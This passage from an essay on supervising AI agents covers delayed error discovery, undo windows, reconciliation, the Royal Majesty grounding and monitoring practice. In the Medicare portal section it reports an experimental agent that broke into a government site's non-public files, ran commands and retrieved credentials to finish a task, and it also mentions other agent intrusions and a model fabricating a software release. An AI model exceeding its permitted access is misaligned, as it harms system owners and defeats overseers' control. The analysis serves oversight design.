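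They then trained a program to decide when to switch between agent and human control in a simulated project. When the agent began in control and incidents had half their normal tendency to cause others, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time. That share rose to 46.4% at the normal tendency and 73.6% at one and a half times normal. Raising the fixed cost of human operation from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that human checking makes further incidents less likely.

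The rule for catching errors treats every run in a class as equally likely to fail. If errors cluster in time, runs soon after a known error deserve more attention than others in their class, and the supervisor can inspect less again after a period without incidents.

This is hard to apply to silent failures because Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor promptly sees when each incident happened and what type it was. When an agent fails silently, the supervisor has no such history, and a period with no reported incidents may only mean that nobody has found the latest errors. Random inspection can recover part of the history. When a reviewer finds an error, the company can inspect the runs just before and after it, along with other runs of the same kind. Yan and colleagues leave delayed detection to future work, but they expect it to let incidents accumulate before the human takes over,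 and possibly to make sustained supervision more valuable.

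## What can be done when an error shows itself only weeks later?

A reviewer can catch an error only if it is visible at the time of review. Suppose a customer's form gives an insurance renewal date as 04/03, meaning 4 March, and the agent records 3 April. A state check that also reads the month first passes the record as a match for the form. The customer discovers the mistake in March, when the insurance runs out.

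The discovery delay is the time between an error and a human learning of it. The undo window is the time during which someone can reverse the action with acceptable effort and expense. Correcting the renewal date takes a minute in February, but by mid-March the customer may have had an uninsured accident.

Other work may also depend on the wrong date by then. A billing program has scheduled its reminders for April, and a manager has used the date in a forecast. Correcting the original record doesn't correct the reminders or the forecast.

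### How hidden errors accumulate

Suppose the agent processes 500 records a day and gets 2% of them wrong. There are 10 bad records after one day and, if nobody finds any, 300 after thirty.

If people find an agent's errors slowly, the supervisor's estimate of its reliability lags behind its actual reliability. Suppose discovery takes 10 days on average and the delays are exponentially distributed, so that a hidden error has the same chance of being found each day, however old it is.

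| Days since the agent started | Bad records so far | Found | Still hidden | Error rate the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 300 | 205 | 95 | 1.4% |
| 90 | 900 | 800 | 100 | 1.8% |

The true rate is 2% throughout, more than three times what the supervisor sees after a week. The lag also hides a sudden drop in accuracy. If an update doubled the error rate after the first few months, the agent would make 20 bad records a day instead of 10, but five days later people would be finding only about 14 a day.

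A supervisor can get a better estimate by counting only records at least 30 days old, since people will have found about 95% of the errors in those. But that estimate describes the agent as it was a month ago, possibly before the latest update.

With an average delay of *m* days and an undo window of *W* days, the share of errors that people find in time is 1 − e^(−*W*/*m*).

| Average discovery delay | Found within a 7-day window | Found within a 14-day window |
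|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50% | 75% |
| 5 days | 75% | 94% |

The share of errors found in time depends only on the ratio of the undo window to the average delay, so doubling the window helps as much as halving the delay. To find 95% of the errors in time, the company needs a window about three times as long as the average delay.

### How long failures stayed hidden in one system

The silent failures that Wu documented in a personal-assistant system lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent blocked its own replies by saving a note in a reserved file. In another case, a program couldn't find a file it needed, switched to a mode without filtering, and ran that way for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry. A monitoring script crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

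The 60-day failure affected backups to an external drive. Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection. The operating system's log finally showed that the system was denying scheduled jobs access to the drive.

How long a failure went unnoticed had little to do with how complicated the code was. Tests or the next run usually exposed ordinary bugs quickly. The failures that went unnoticed longest were in the connections between components, such as a mismatch between the list of jobs that should run and the schedule of jobs that actually ran. Each component was simple and worked on its own, but no test covered the combination.

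People caught about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow or a missing analysis from the previous day. Wu cautions that this share may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Finding a silent failure typically took 10 to 100 times as long as fixing it.

The collection leaves out failures that were still hidden when the study ended, so the longest delays are unknown. Because the system had been running for only about three months, the data could hardly have included a failure that stayed hidden for much longer than 60 days.

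Wu's results also cast doubt on the assumption of exponential delays. If ordinary bugs are found quickly and faulty connections slowly, an error that has survived for a month is probably one that is hard to find. Suppose half of the errors take one day to find on average and the other half take 19. The overall average is still 10 days, but people find 65% of the errors within a week, compared with 50% under the exponential assumption. After a month, about 10% are still hidden, compared with 5% under that assumption. A company that knows only its average delay could therefore badly underestimate how many old errors remain.

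### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

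The trouble had started the day before, about 52 minutes into the voyage, when the satellite receiver's antenna cable separated. Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. It marked these estimates as invalid, but the NTSB found that the autopilot's software did not check for the mark. The autopilot therefore followed the estimates for about 33 hours without correcting for wind, current and sea.

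This failure also occurred in a connection between components. In their causal analysis of the accident, Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) note that the autopilot and the receiver came from different manufacturers. The receiver had registered the error, but the signal got lost between the two devices.

Wind and sea pushed the ship off course by an average of about half a mile an hour. A check shortly after the cable failed would have shown almost nothing wrong. For most of the voyage the error did no harm, and the crew could have corrected it with a small change of course, but they could no longer undo it once the ship reached the shoal.

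The crew had several ways to discover the error:

| Cross-check | What it offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land | A position that did not depend on satellites | The crew plotted it only after the grounding |
| Radar at a longer range | The coast of Nantucket, about ten miles to the northwest | The crew increased the range only after the grounding |
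| Lookouts | Reports of high red lights and then of "blue and white water dead ahead" | The second officer took no action |

Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* describes how nobody told the ship's master about the red lights. He asked whether the watch had sighted an expected buoy and was told it had. He looked at the chart and the planned track on the radar, found nothing wrong and left the bridge.

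The ship also had an automatic cross-check. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and would sound a loud alarm if it differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates left out the same drift, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. The Loran-C position would have exposed the error because it came from a different source, but the crew had to choose to check it, and they saw little on the bridge displays to make them do so.

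### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Dates here are in Australian time, and the access took place on 18 June in the United States.

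| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

The agent was an experimental model in internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to the OpenAI statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of the service. While looking for the answer, it ran commands, retrieved internal files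 and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the access at the time. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing earlier runs, a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, according to the company's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Without that more conspicuous incident, OpenAI might not have looked. The Australian investigation will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

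Nobody at OpenAI knew about the error for almost eight weeks. OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the government, a delay it attributes to "validating and investigating the facts" in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for public tip-offs, which the agency checked once a day. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened only the first of these three delays.

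Validating first can avoid wasting the recipient's time on a false report, but the vulnerability remained open while OpenAI investigated, and the first account was still incomplete. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement lists credentials among the things it retrieved. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

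The case also shows how expensive it is to search for old errors. OpenAI is reviewing runs back to November 2025, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that this could take months. The review covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day. On 29 September, it found that agents had also accessed non-public data on bushfires through a New South Wales government website in June, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). The finding came almost seven weeks after OpenAI recorded the Medicare access.

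OpenAI now blocks live internet access in these research environments and gives models stored copies of web pages instead. It also believes its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare access and alerted staff immediately, but this self-assessment applies to a kind of incident the company already knows about.

### Keeping the undo window open

The most direct response to a long discovery delay is to postpone the irreversible step. An agent can move files to a holding area instead of deleting them, or prepare a payment that the bank sends a week later. In the earlier example, extending the undo window from 7 to 14 days raised the share of errors found in time from 50% to 75%.

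A waiting period delays everyone, including customers whose refunds are correct. Storing files costs money, and a company may have a legal duty to delete personal data promptly. The wait also achieves nothing if nobody examines the work before it ends. Because of these drawbacks, a waiting period makes most sense for actions where the eventual loss would be large.

A staged release also limits the damage, by giving a new agent only part of the work at first. If the agent with the 2% error rate handles 50 records a day instead of 500, it makes 10 errors in the first ten days instead of 100. The company gives up some of the agent's benefit during the trial, and a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. A fault that affects one record in 1,000 has about a 39% chance of appearing in the 500 records handled in those ten days.

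Slow discovery also weakens the trial. With an average delay of 10 days, the company will have found only about four of the 10 errors by the time the trial ends. It should therefore wait for some time after the trial before it expands the agent's role, so that more of the errors can surface.

### Tracing the damage

When somebody notices a wrong renewal date, the company has to find the other records with the same mistake and everything that depends on them. This is much easier if each record shows which run and model version produced it and which form the agent read. Later documents also need links to the records they were based on.

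Without such links, someone may have to check all 15,000 records from the past month to find the 300 bad ones. At $5 a check, that costs $75,000. If the links show that the mistake affects only the 600 forms from one branch, where customers write the day before the month, the cost falls to $3,000.

The links take up storage and can contain personal data, which the company then has to protect. They are also hard to maintain when an agent combines many sources in one text. One of the fabrications in Wu's collection arose because a model received a list of research papers without being told where the list came from. The model inferred that the user's own project had succeeded and announced a software release that had never happened. The system now labels each source with its type and reliability before a model reads it.

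### Looking again with new information

Repeating the original check a week later is often pointless. If the program still reads 04/03 as 3 April, the record will pass again. A later check needs information the first one didn't have, such as a customer's reply, a settled payment or a confirmation from another company.

Reconciliation compares the company's records with records that somebody else maintains. The company in the example could compare its renewal dates with the insurer's list every week, and its refunds with a bank statement. Because reconciliation compares whole lists, it can also reveal a refund that the agent never made, which a check of completed refunds would miss. But the two lists must come from separate sources, or they may agree because they contain the same error, as the two position estimates did on the *Royal Majesty*.

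Much of the work of reconciliation is explaining harmless differences, such as a refund that appears in the company's ledger on Monday and on the bank statement on Wednesday. Wu's experience suggests caution about letting software correct differences automatically. He built a program that compared the jobs, services and model providers that should be running with those that were. When the program also made corrections, a fault in it repeatedly created duplicate entries in the job schedule. The program caused three incidents before Wu restricted it, and audits may no longer change anything.

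Scheduled re-checks work best shortly before the undo window closes, when the most new information is available and errors can still be undone. Suppose the window is seven days and errors take an average of 10 days to surface. If a re-check on the sixth day catches 60% of the errors that are still hidden, the share found in time rises from about 50% to about 80%. But re-checking 500 records a day at $5 each costs $2,500 a day and catches only about three extra errors. That is worthwhile only if software can do most of the work or each error would cost more than about $800.

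People can also review the output without looking for a specific fault. Wu spent half an hour a week using the system as an ordinary user would, without doing any programming. He considered whether there were too many alerts, whether messages arrived on time and contained enough information, and whether the answers were good. This continued to find more silent failures than the automated checks did. It takes 26 hours a year, which is little time for a system with one user but would cover only a tiny part of a large company's output.

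Wu also recommends that every incident report record how long the failure was silent and who noticed it. A company that does this can estimate its discovery delay from its own history, although the failures it hasn't found yet will make the estimate too low.

### When a missing report is the alarm

Under Taylor's original scheme, the manager got a report even when nothing had gone wrong. A company can similarly require a short report after every run, stating, for example, that the agent received 500 records, updated 500 and rejected none. If the report has not arrived by nine o'clock, a separate program raises the alarm. This catches a run that hangs, like the one the Codex user described, and a job that somebody forgot to schedule.

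The program that waits for the report must not depend on the system it watches. After the monitoring script had been down for a week, Wu made it update a small file regularly and had an independent job check the file's age. Alerts about the messaging gateway now use a second route that works even when the gateway is down.

Late reports will cause some false alarms. If 40 jobs each report daily and each is late one day in 200, the supervisor will get about one false alarm every five days. A longer grace period reduces false alarms but delays the real ones.

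A report that arrives on time shows only that the job ran. The agent that misread the renewal dates would have reported every day that it had received 500 records and updated 500. The report is more useful if it includes figures someone can check against an outside record, such as the number of policies due for renewal in March, which the insurer also knows.

This kind of alarm also works only if the recipient knows a report is due. Employees who run an export every Monday will notice on Tuesday if nothing has arrived. Services Australia had no reason to expect a message from OpenAI in June, July or August, so not receiving one could not have alerted anyone there.
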